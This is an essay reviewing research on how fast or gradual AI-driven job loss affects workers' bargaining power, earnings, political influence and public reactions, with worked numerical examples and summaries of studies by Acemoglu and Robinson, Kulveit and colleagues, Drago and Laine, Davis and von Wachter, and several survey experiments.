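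A group that poses a strong but temporary threat can therefore win more than one that poses a constant threat. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat had brought it close to revolution. British workers were less organised, yet Parliament extended the vote in 1832, soon after the Swing riots, and again in 1867 and 1884.

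Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties, but their own account of France includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power a year later. They also accept that governments sometimes grant rights without facing a serious threat. They attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changed social values, and say it did not greatly affect redistribution between rich and poor. Protecting displaced workers could require a lot of redistribution, so in their framework it is less likely to come from goodwill alone.

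A concession can also last if it transfers property. Under threat from communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that in such cases an early transfer lets poor families build wealth themselves, so inequality stays low even after the threat has gone. Neither country became a democracy until much later, so the families who received land gained lasting wealth without political power.

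### When employers need workers less each year

In this model the threat comes and goes at random, so it can return after a quiet year. But workers whom AI makes less necessary cannot expect their leverage to return, which makes promises of future payments even harder to believe.

Suppose a strike would cost the owners of a country's businesses 60 units a year, and automation reduces this cost by 10 percent each year. The workers demand a transfer of 30 units a year, and the owners pay as long as a strike would cost them more than that. A strike would cost 31.9 units in year 6 and 28.7 in year 7, so in year 7 the owners can stop paying and accept the strike.

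The workers could instead demand, at the start, a share of the businesses that pays 30 a year. If the owners also value each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, giving up 30 a year for ever costs them 300 in today's terms. A stoppage that began now and never ended would cost them more:

60 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 316

One factor of 0.9 accounts for the falling cost of the stoppage and the other for discounting. The owners would therefore rather grant the stake. A year later the same threat is worth only 284, and they would refuse the stake. They would still grant a smaller one, but the largest stake the workers can win shrinks by 10 percent with each year of delay, from 31.6 a year at the start to 18.6 in year 5 and 11.0 in year 10.

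The owners would much prefer to pay the transfer, since seven payments of 30 cost them only 157 in today's terms. To get the stake, the workers have to turn down money they could have at once, and they have reason to do so only if they expect their leverage to decline. If AI displaces few people, a stoppage keeps costing 60, the owners go on paying the transfer, and the workers will not have needed the stake.

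A stake may outlast the leverage that won it because the owners would have to act to take it away, for example by changing the law, and the courts that protect their shares also protect the workers'. A transfer ends as soon as the owners stop paying. Leicht draws a similar distinction in AI policy, pointing out that a government could stop paying a basic income once people had lost their leverage. He considers a permanent share of computing power, which OpenAI's head Sam Altman has promoted, more durable. But recipients could sell their share, and it would then be little different from a basic income. People who had just lost their jobs would be under the most pressure to sell.

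The table compares what a year's stoppage would cost the owners if AI takes over the work gradually, suddenly takes over all of it in year 7, or suddenly takes over part of it in year 7. In the partial case, the cost drops to 40 that year and then falls by 10 percent a year.

| Year | Gradual loss | Sudden total loss | Sudden partial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 60 | 60 |
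| 6 | 31.9 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 0 | 29.2 |

A sudden loss of all jobs alarms everyone just when workers have no labor left to withhold. Advance warning would help only if they acted on it early. If everyone knew in year 6 that the loss was a year away, a strike threat would be worth 60 in total, enough for a stake that pays 6 a year.

After a partial shock, the workers can still enforce the transfer of 30 for a few years, or win a stake that pays about 21 a year. On the gradual path they could win only about 15 in year 7. A sudden shock therefore helps workers only if it is partial. The Great Depression, which led to the New Deal, was partial because American employers still needed most of the workforce. But workers who recognised a gradual decline in year 0 could have won 31.6, more than after either shock. The case for preferring a sudden loss therefore depends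 on the attention link, because it assumes that people would miss a gradual decline.

The example ignores what a strike costs the strikers and assumes that leverage falls from the first year, though it could rise for a while. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If leverage follows wages, workers would have more time to bargain than the example allows, but less reason to think they needed to.

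The example also treats leverage as the power to strike, whereas the threat in Acemoglu and Robinson's model is revolution, which people can join without a job. Displacement might even strengthen that threat by giving more people a grievance. The commitment argument applies fully to displaced workers only if AI also makes revolts easier to defeat.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would. They explain why economies and governments serve people tolerably well today, and why this could change even if no AI system tried to seize power. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them, and Kulveit's group thinks this second influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

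Their economic argument starts with people earning money by working and businesses making what those people want to buy. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. As AI becomes better and cheaper at more tasks, competition pushes firms to adopt it, even when their managers would rather keep their staff. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which weakens human skills before automation is complete. As income moves away from workers, businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

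At first, people might still become richer through investments or government payments, but their share of total spending would shrink, giving them less influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the country's output is growing quickly.

The same argument applies to the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need led rulers to make their institutions more inclusive. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated and productive. If AI also replaced soldiers and police officers, the government would not have to worry about them refusing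 orders. It might also use AI surveillance to identify and stop protest movements before they grew. Revolts, like strikes, would then lose their force, which is a condition the commitment argument depends on.

The group thinks taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would not solve this problem. Citizens can put pressure on the state when their taxes finance it. Living on state payments would offset their weakness in the economy, but it would also expose them to pressure from a government that they depend on more and that needs them less.

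Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice this and coordinate to stop it. They answer that a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. If voters want the state to limit automation, companies that profit from it can spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they have more to spend next time. A country that restricts AI despite this pressure may fall behind countries that do not.

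This answer explains why people might fail to stop a process they can see, but gives little reason to think they would not see it. It therefore supports the organisation and policy links of the pessimists' chain more than the attention link. It also leaves open how quickly influence would decline. People might lose influence in proportion to the work they lose, or they might keep most of their influence until hardly any work is left, in which case a response in year 15 would not be too late. Kulveit's group proposes measures that would help settle this, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, but its argument relies on reasoning and historical illustrations.

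### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument with a comparison that researchers can test. They begin with large companies, where they expect most managers to respond to better AI first by hiring fewer junior staff, and then by laying people off when a recession or a bad quarter gives them an occasion. They expect the same pattern to reach more senior staff as the systems improve. Displacement on this path is gradual for long periods, broken by sudden steps.

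They then argue that governments and companies which earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, and call this the intelligence curse. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil does not need a well-educated population for tax revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when the budgets of rich countries depend on AI companies about as much as those two countries' budgets depend on oil.

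But countries with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt build a welfare state, while others keep the money for themselves and their circle.

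Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression, and they expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts much less dangerous to governments. Still, Oman's public services improved over roughly four decades, so transfers can last a long time where rulers still feel threatened, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of frequent danger.

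Norway avoided the curse in a different way. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it discovered oil, and its state investment fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. These findings support the pessimists' view that people should build protective institutions before the new wealth arrives. They also give reason for confidence to established democracies, which already have many of those institutions.

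Political scientists disagree about whether resource wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross compared countries in a 2001 study and found that those dependent on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that other differences between countries may explain both reliance on oil and lack of democracy. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing reliance on resources to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the danger from AI depends partly on how much of its profit reaches governments directly.

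Even a well-established resource curse would be an imperfect guide to AI. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run their armies and offices. But many oil states became rich before they had strong courts, parties or unions. The Democratic Republic of Congo, another of their examples, is a weak test of the resource curse. Most of its people live in extreme poverty despite untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but minerals still in the ground provide no income that could free the government from relying on taxpayers, and the country has a long history of war.

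### Pensioners, voters and shareholders

Pensioners show that a large group can have the political power to defend its income without being useful to employers. Most have left the labour market for good and cannot strike, yet politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to need pensions themselves.

It is less reassuring about a society in which few people work. Pensioners earned their claims while they had jobs, and governments still need the taxes and labour of the workers who fund pensions. Pensions therefore resemble the stake in the strike example, which workers secure while they have leverage and keep afterwards. Young people who have never been hired have no such claim, and employed voters may not expect to end up in the same situation.

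The right to vote is a harder problem for the pessimists. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor no longer need to threaten anyone once they can vote, because they are the majority and set taxes themselves. If this holds for existing democracies, displaced workers already have the lasting institution that the commitment argument says they need. Their voting power might even grow as more people lose their jobs, since each of them is another potential vote for redistribution.

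The pessimists must therefore show that voters lose influence when governments stop needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft laws and make decisions that voters could not follow. They add that a government would lose less by reducing citizens' rights if those citizens contributed little to its revenue. Resource-rich states are the closest real-world evidence for this, but researchers dispute what that evidence means.

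A family with enough shares or land also keeps an income when its members stop working, and it may become much richer if AI raises profits. But this protects people in proportion to what they already own. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, argues that AI which replaces labour would entrench those who already hold power. It counts factories and data centres as capital, along with money. Families who live almost entirely on wages would be safe only if they acquired a stake before they lost their jobs.

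Owning assets is not always enough to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position. A stake in today's companies could lose importance in the same way if new AI firms overtook them. The shareholders might live comfortably and still have little say in what happened next.

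### Resistance before and after the losses

Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition, and argues that people can organise against a change they only expect. He thinks these expectations could become strong enough to redirect AI's development or use, a point he calls a "social singularity", before the technology has transformed society. If he is right, workers need not wait for mass displacement before bargaining. In the strike example, they would bargain in year 0, when they could win the largest stake.

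He gives several reasons to expect strong resistance. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than those earlier machines displaced. Ideas can also spread rapidly through a population even when the problem behind them grows steadily, as in threshold models of protest. He expects the outcome to differ between countries, and suggests that the European Union's tradition of employment protection and social security may help it absorb job losses. This counts against the global and permanent loss of influence that Kulveit's group fears.

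But in Jedlička's account, as the AI industry grows, more people also depend on it for their jobs and incomes, and they may join its owners in defending it. The longer resistance takes to form, the larger this group could become. The divided workforce in the sequencing models would then include people who gain from displacement throughout and never have a reason to change sides.

He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning. He adds that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. His critique makes it less plausible that people will stay passive forever, but it does not show that they will act while their labour still gives them leverage. If they first organised in year 15 of the strike example, the owners would lose only 12.4 units a year from a stoppage. They would have to rely on their votes,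 or on disorder that the authorities could not contain.

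## What fast and slow job loss cost workers and the economy

Slow job loss may weaken workers' bargaining position, but it also spares many of them a layoff. Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people loses 30,000 jobs, and 3 percent of its workers retire or leave for good each year. If the cuts take ten years and employers hire nobody in that time, departures account for about 26,300 of them:

100,000 × (1 − 0.97^10) ≈ 26,300

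Employers have to dismiss only the other 3,700. If the cuts take two years, departures account for about 5,900 and employers dismiss the other 24,100. The number of dismissals also depends on the departure rate. At the 8 percent rate in the earlier example of a shrinking occupation, employers dismiss no one if the decline takes ten years and about 14,600 workers if it takes two.

The slow path also has losers, but most of them never worked in the occupation. If the occupation had stayed at 100,000 workers, employers would have hired 3,000 people a year to replace those who left. On the slow path, they hire nobody for ten years. On the fast path, they hire nobody for two years and then 2,100 people a year, enough to keep the workforce at 70,000.

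| Over ten years | Layoffs | Openings that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts spread over ten years | 3,700 | 30,000 |
| Cuts made in two years | 24,100 | 13,200 |

Failing to get a job usually harms a worker less than losing one. A 22-year-old who can't get hired by an accounting firm can train for something else, and has no seniority or long experience to lose. But a bad start has lasting effects, and people who enter the labour market during a recession earn less for years afterwards. Imas and colleagues describe early studies of AI in which junior employment in exposed occupations has fallen because firms are hiring less, while senior employment has held steady.

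Part of the slow path's advantage is that jobs disappear later. If both declines are steady, the slow one removes about 150,000 years of work from the occupation over the decade, and the fast one removes about 270,000. But a country that slows the cuts also waits longer for the benefits of automation, such as cheaper goods and services.

### The cost of a layoff

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how much workers lose in earnings after a mass layoff. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had worked for their employer for at least three years and left during a mass layoff. They defined a mass layoff as a firm with at least 50 staff shrinking by 30 percent or more within two years. They compared these men's earnings with those of similar men who stayed in their jobs.

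In the first year, the men who lost their jobs during an economic expansion earned less than they otherwise would have, by 25 percent of their former pay. For those who lost their jobs in a recession, the gap was 39 percent. Ten to twenty years later, it was still about 10 percent for the first group and 15 to 20 percent for the second. Over twenty years, with future earnings discounted at 5 percent a year, the average loss was 1.7 years of former pay, or 11.9 percent of what the men would have earned.

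The loss rose steeply with the national unemployment rate, from about 1.1 years of pay when unemployment was below 5 percent to 2.8 years when it was 8 percent or more. Health suffers as well. Davis and von Wachter cite a 2009 study of men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, whose death rates at first rose by up to 100 percent. They describe this as a very bad case, because the recession there was unusually deep.

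Employers may dismiss their least productive workers first, which would inflate estimates of the cost of losing a job. To check this, von Wachter and two other researchers estimated the loss by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms. The results were very similar. The choice of comparison group matters more, as the estimated loss falls by about a quarter if the group includes men who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs.

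How deeply a single employer cuts seems to matter little, since the losses were similar when the researchers counted only firms that had shed at least 80 percent of their staff. The number of other people looking for work matters more. Davis and von Wachter estimate that American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and many of these layoffs caused little hardship. Another 24,100 would hardly change anyone's chances of finding a job. But if AI cut jobs in dozens of large occupations in the same two years, the people it displaced would compete with one another for the remaining vacancies. The economic case for slower job loss is therefore strongest when AI displaces workers across many occupations.

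### Occupations that shrink over decades

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied slower job losses. They used official American career handbooks to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their US jobs since the mid-1980s. They took Swedes who worked in those occupations in 1985, followed them until 2013, and compared them with Swedes of the same sex, age, education, income and location whose occupations had not declined. Employment in the declining occupations ended up roughly 18 to 33 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

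People who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the whole period. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 percent less. Many had moved to other occupations, and some of the middle-aged had retired slightly early. Those who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more, between 8 and 11 percent. Losses were also larger during Sweden's recessions.

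Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept the losses down. But the same researchers found similarly modest losses in the United States, though with less precise data.

The Swedish loss of 2 to 5 percent can't be compared directly with the larger 11.9 percent loss that Davis and von Wachter found, because they are averages over different groups. The Swedish figure covers everyone who started in the occupation, including people who never lost a job, while the American one covers only people who did. In the two-year example, if 24,100 of 100,000 workers each lose 11.9 percent, the average loss across the occupation is 2.9 percent. If they each lose 19.8 percent, the American figure when unemployment is 8 percent or more, the average is 4.8 percent. Both averages fall within the Swedish range.

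This comparison is rough, because it combines two countries and leaves out lower pay for those who keep their jobs. It still suggests that slow decline may spread losses more thinly without making the total much smaller. That is a benefit, since most households can cope more easily with losing a few percent of their income than with losing almost three years' pay. A smaller programme for existing workers, aimed at the lowest paid, might therefore be a proportionate response to slow losses. But neither study includes people who would have entered these occupations later, who are the largest group of losers on the slow path.

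### Waiting for a new generation

Slow displacement helps workers only if they can use the extra time to move into other work. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into occupations that benefited from two waves of technology. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and similar workers. Employment in these occupations grew quickly, and older and younger men contributed about equally to the growth.

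After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand for scientists, managers and instructors. Their relative pay rose quickly, but their relative employment grew only after 2000, and entirely among younger workers. Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast with 1900 to skills. Men in other occupations at that time already did work fairly similar to the new factory jobs, but the occupations growing in 1980 required skills that older workers in other fields mostly lacked.

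Their model reproduces both patterns. When older workers can switch occupations, employment adjusts within years. When they cannot, relative pay in the growing occupations rises until enough young people train for them, and the adjustment takes as long as one generation takes to replace another. With this slower adjustment, total consumption grows more slowly and most of the benefit goes to people born later. In one comparison, making it much easier for existing workers to switch reduced the welfare loss from slow adjustment by a third.

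These results help to distinguish how fast workers lose jobs from how fast growing occupations can absorb them. Gradual job loss gives workers more time to move, but they may still not have enough if adjustment is slow. If AI displaces people within five years but the growing occupations can recruit only from the next generation, many older workers will have no new occupation to move into. However, the study covers occupations that gained from new technology and does not follow workers displaced by that technology.

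### The best speed for automation

If workers need time to adjust, a government might improve their welfare by slowing automation. Adão and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Beraja and Zorzi as showing that the best policy depends on how quickly the economy adjusts. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) calculates a best speed for automation. He fixes the share of jobs that AI eventually automates and varies only how quickly AI automates them.

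In his model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve with speed κ. If AI eventually automates a share i of all jobs, the yearly rate of displacement peaks at

i × κ / 4

With i at 0.3 and κ at 0.4, adoption takes about 11 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and displacement peaks at 3 percent of jobs a year. Raising κ to 2 shortens adoption to about 2 years and raises the peak to 15 percent a year.

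Displaced workers then enter retraining. Each year, a proportion ρ of them find new work and a proportion μ give up and leave the labour force for good. If both rates were constant, the share of displaced workers who eventually gave up would be

μ / (ρ + μ)

The speed of adoption does not appear in this formula. With ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.1, a fifth of displaced workers would give up whether AI displaced them over two years or twenty. Fast adoption would raise unemployment for a while, but the same number of people would leave work permanently.

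Levy Yeyati's result therefore depends on his assumption that people give up more readily when many others are competing for retraining places or when the remaining jobs pay little. If crowding doubles μ to 0.2, a third of displaced workers give up permanently instead of a fifth, or 10,000 out of 30,000 instead of 6,000. Davis and von Wachter's evidence that laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high makes the assumption plausible, but they did not measure whether people stopped looking for work.

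Under these assumptions, welfare is highest at an intermediate speed, because very slow adoption delays the gains from automation and very fast adoption puts too many people out of work permanently. Levy Yeyati argues that firms left to themselves will adopt faster than is best, because no firm considers that the workers it displaces make retraining more crowded for those displaced by other firms. Better retraining raises the best speed, so he recommends expanding retraining and then letting adoption accelerate.

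The model probably understates one advantage of slow job loss. It assumes that every displaced worker becomes unemployed, so it omits the retirements that cover most of the cuts in the ten-year example. The model also shows how fast displacement could escape notice. Once many people have left the labour force, the remaining workers are scarcer and can earn more than they would have after slow adoption. A government that watched only wages would conclude that fast adoption had gone well.

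### When job losses reduce spending

Fast displacement could also reduce demand for what businesses sell. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, assumes that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do. Suppose workers spend 80 percent and owners 20 percent. If labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 55 percent, consumer spending falls from 56 to 53 percent of output. Over ten years, this is a decline of 0.3 percentage points a year, which investment or public spending could easily offset. Over two years, it is 1.5 points a year.

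Chen also assumes that firms respond to disappointing sales by replacing more workers to cut costs. AI creates some new work for people too, such as checking its output, but with diminishing returns as it improves. The change in labour's share of income is then

new work − direct replacement − extra replacement caused by weak sales

If new work appears quickly enough, labour's share of income holds steady or rises. If it appears more slowly, the share falls before settling at a lower level. In the worst case, each round of job losses reduces spending so much that the next round is at least as large. If every 100 job losses led to another 50, an initial loss of 100 jobs would eventually grow to 200, but if they led to another 100, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it.

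Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. Its central mathematical claim, that AI progress above a certain speed causes this runaway decline, needs a better proof. As printed, the stability condition is easier to satisfy when direct replacement responds more strongly to AI progress, but Chen concludes the opposite. The general mechanism is still plausible, but Chen does not establish how fast AI would have to improve to trigger it. Chen also acknowledges that new work has historically roughly offset the work that machines took over.

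The paper also offers some support for the pessimists' claim that gradual job losses draw little attention. Chen expects firms to freeze hiring before laying off workers, and points out that jobs that are never created are the hardest kind of displacement to detect as it happens. By the time unemployment figures rose, the decline in spending could already be well advanced.

### Slow losses that become sudden

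Technology may improve steadily while employers cut jobs in bursts. Levy Yeyati cites a 2012 study by Jaimovich and Siu, which found that routine jobs were lost mostly in recessions and did not return afterwards. The AI Frontiers commentary *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research finding that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession, but does not specify which recessions this figure covers.

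Such bursts would remove much of the benefit of a long decline. Suppose that 20,000 of the 30,000 cuts in the ten-year example fall in a single recession year. Departures would cover only about 3,000 of them, so employers would dismiss roughly 17,000 people instead of 3,700. These people would also lose their jobs when unemployment is high and new jobs are hardest to find. Drago and Laine expect AI to follow this pattern.

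Even without new technology, recessions reduce employment in factories and construction, where much of the work is routine. The timing of the losses is therefore weak evidence that machines caused them. The jobs' failure to return is better evidence, although they would also stay lost if production had moved abroad permanently.

If displacement clusters in recessions, it is less likely to go unnoticed. Davis and von Wachter found in American opinion surveys that workers' fears of losing their jobs and not finding new ones closely followed actual job market conditions, and rose sharply around the 2008 financial crisis. But people who lose their jobs in a recession may blame banks or the government, and then demand a stimulus instead of a policy on automation. Those measures might expire once growth returns, even if the jobs do not come back.

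Displacement could also speed up without a recession. In the model by Imas and colleagues, an industry may shed workers gradually from mixed human-AI firms and then lose the rest when all-AI firms take over. The researchers distinguish AI's competence at individual tasks from its coordination, which is how well AI agents work together. In one worked example, they hold coordination fixed and raise competence. The model allows fractions of a worker, and a mixed firm smoothly reduces its human specialists from 4.58 to zero.

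Another example holds competence fixed and improves coordination instead. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale. At that point human firms can no longer compete, and all twelve lose their jobs.

Attrition offers little protection against a sudden loss of this kind, because the human firms close and so cannot wait for their staff to retire. Whether workers would get any warning depends on the market. Where all-AI firms already operate, pay falls before employment does. Suppose an AI agent costs 1 unit to run, an all-human firm produces 100 units per worker, and people will accept a wage as low as 0.5. When all-AI firms also produce 100 units per agent, human workers earn 1. When AI firms reach 150, the human wage falls to 0.67 but everyone keeps their job. Above 200, they all lose their jobs. In the example of the twelve specialists,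 however, workers earn more than the lowest wage they would accept until they lose their jobs.

In this model, job loss is "sudden" if a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of jobs. The term doesn't refer to how quickly the jobs disappear, because firms in the model reorganise instantly. Real companies need time to build all-AI competitors, win customers and satisfy regulators, so a sudden loss in the model could take several years in practice.

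Imas and colleagues cite early evidence that, after generative AI arrived, jobs and earnings fell in online freelance markets, where people mostly work alone and coordination gives them little advantage. They argue that poor coordination between AI agents still limits how far AI can replace workers in larger organisations. They warn that an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up in standard AI tests, which mostly measure individual tasks. They recommend testing how output grows as more copies of a system work together, and tracking what firms spend on AI relative to wages.

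## Experiments on how people react to news of job loss

Experiments can separate the speed of job losses from their size, but the main ones on automation vary other things, such as the date when AI arrives, the degree of risk, its cause, or a politician's account of it. They still provide evidence about attention and organisation, the first two steps in the pessimists' argument.

### A nearer date

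Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the experiment that comes closest to testing how the pace of job loss affects people's reactions. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 American adults and divided them at random into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

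A forecast with a nearer date generally did not make people more worried about losing work, and it did not increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecasts, they found that reading any of them raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for policies.

Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each forecast said that experts expected machines to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecasts hardly changed participants' estimates of when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the forecasts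 with nearer dates.

Each forecast named a single year, so the experiment varied how soon the losses would come, not how quickly they would follow one another. Readers may still have imagined a pace, such as 36 years of slow decline for "2060" or a collapse within two years for "2026". If many did, the result counts against the idea that fast losses cause more alarm. But people may also have ignored the 2026 forecast because they did not believe it, a problem that would affect any experiment that describes a sudden loss.

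The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the date, though a large one is unlikely. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, a comparison of two such groups would detect a true difference of 8 percentage points about eight times in ten, and a difference of 4 points about three times in ten.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. If the theory is right, a threat in 2026 should feel more concrete than one in 2060. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The part on distance in time repeated a 1998 experiment, this time with 2,941 people.

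In the original experiment, one group thought about distant events and another about near ones. The first group thought more abstractly by 0.92 standard deviations, which would mean that its average member thought more abstractly than about 82 percent of the second group. Calderon and colleagues found a difference of 0.08, which lowers the figure to about 53 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. Their result makes it less surprising that the date of AI's arrival had so little effect. It has no direct bearing on pace, because a fast and a slow decline that start on the same day are equally near.

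### From opinions to petitions

People may change their minds about a problem without acting on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both opinions and willingness to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and the others did not.

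The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined both predictions and called the future uncertain. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and why. They could also sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

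Of the people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change in percentage points among those who read each statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
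| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but a movement against displacement would use a message more like the pessimistic one. That statement increased demand for government action but did not significantly change people's willingness to sign. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, a true increase in willingness to sign of more than about five points is unlikely.

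The gap between saying and doing was much larger than any of these effects. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so their findings on mobilisation cover only stated willingness. Signing an online petition also takes far less effort than joining a strike.

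Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. If concern about job losses faded that quickly, a shifting baseline would be plausible, but a few paragraphs by an invented politician are easier to forget than a closed office, and people in a declining occupation keep getting new reminders. With about 750 people in each group, the second survey would also probably have missed an effect half the size of the original one.

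Battiston and colleagues use their results to explain why political parties have said so little about AI. Parties often look for issues that divide voters, but these statements moved people away from their earlier views. The pessimistic statement, for example, raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Populist parties would therefore gain little from an extreme position, and the researchers think they are probably right to wait.

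If this explanation is right, public inattention did little to cause the weak political response in 2024. Almost two-thirds of the people who read no statement already wanted politicians to act, when AI had displaced few workers. The difficulty was turning that wish into organised pressure or a party programme. That difficulty could persist even if job losses became sudden, although a large shock might also make the public less moderate.

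### When the risk is personal

News about a person's own occupation may affect them more than a statement about the economy. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. Participants first estimated their chance of losing their job, or of not finding one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI, and the average estimate was about 35 percent.

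Half of the participants then saw a risk figure for their occupation next to their own estimate. The figure was the average of what workers in that occupation had feared in a 2020 survey, not a measured risk. Some read that it came from a study by economists at the University of Oxford, and others read that it reflected the opinion of people like them. The stated source made no clear difference.

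Responses did vary with the gap between the figure and a person's own estimate. For every 100 percentage points by which the figure was higher, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations and the stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union rose by 6.6 points. People did not become more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, but they became about 5 points more likely to say they would not vote in the next presidential election, which would weaken the influence that displaced workers are supposed to keep by voting.

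The results also provide a rough test of attention thresholds. If people reacted only to very bad news, moderately bad news should have had almost no effect. Golin and Rauh found that figures up to 50 points worse than expected raised the intention to join a union by 2.8 points, while figures 50 to 100 points worse raised it by 9.3. This response is close to proportional, since the midpoint of the second range (75) is three times that of the first (25) and the effect is 3.3 times as large. Golin and Rauh nevertheless describe it as convex, meaning that it grows faster than the bad news does. An average can still hide thresholds that differ from person to person, and each participant received only one piece of news.

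In the earlier example of an occupation that loses 30 percent of its jobs, the risk of dismissal was 20.4 points higher if the cuts took two years instead of ten. If everyone knew this, the difference would raise the intention to join a union by about

6.6 × 0.204 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

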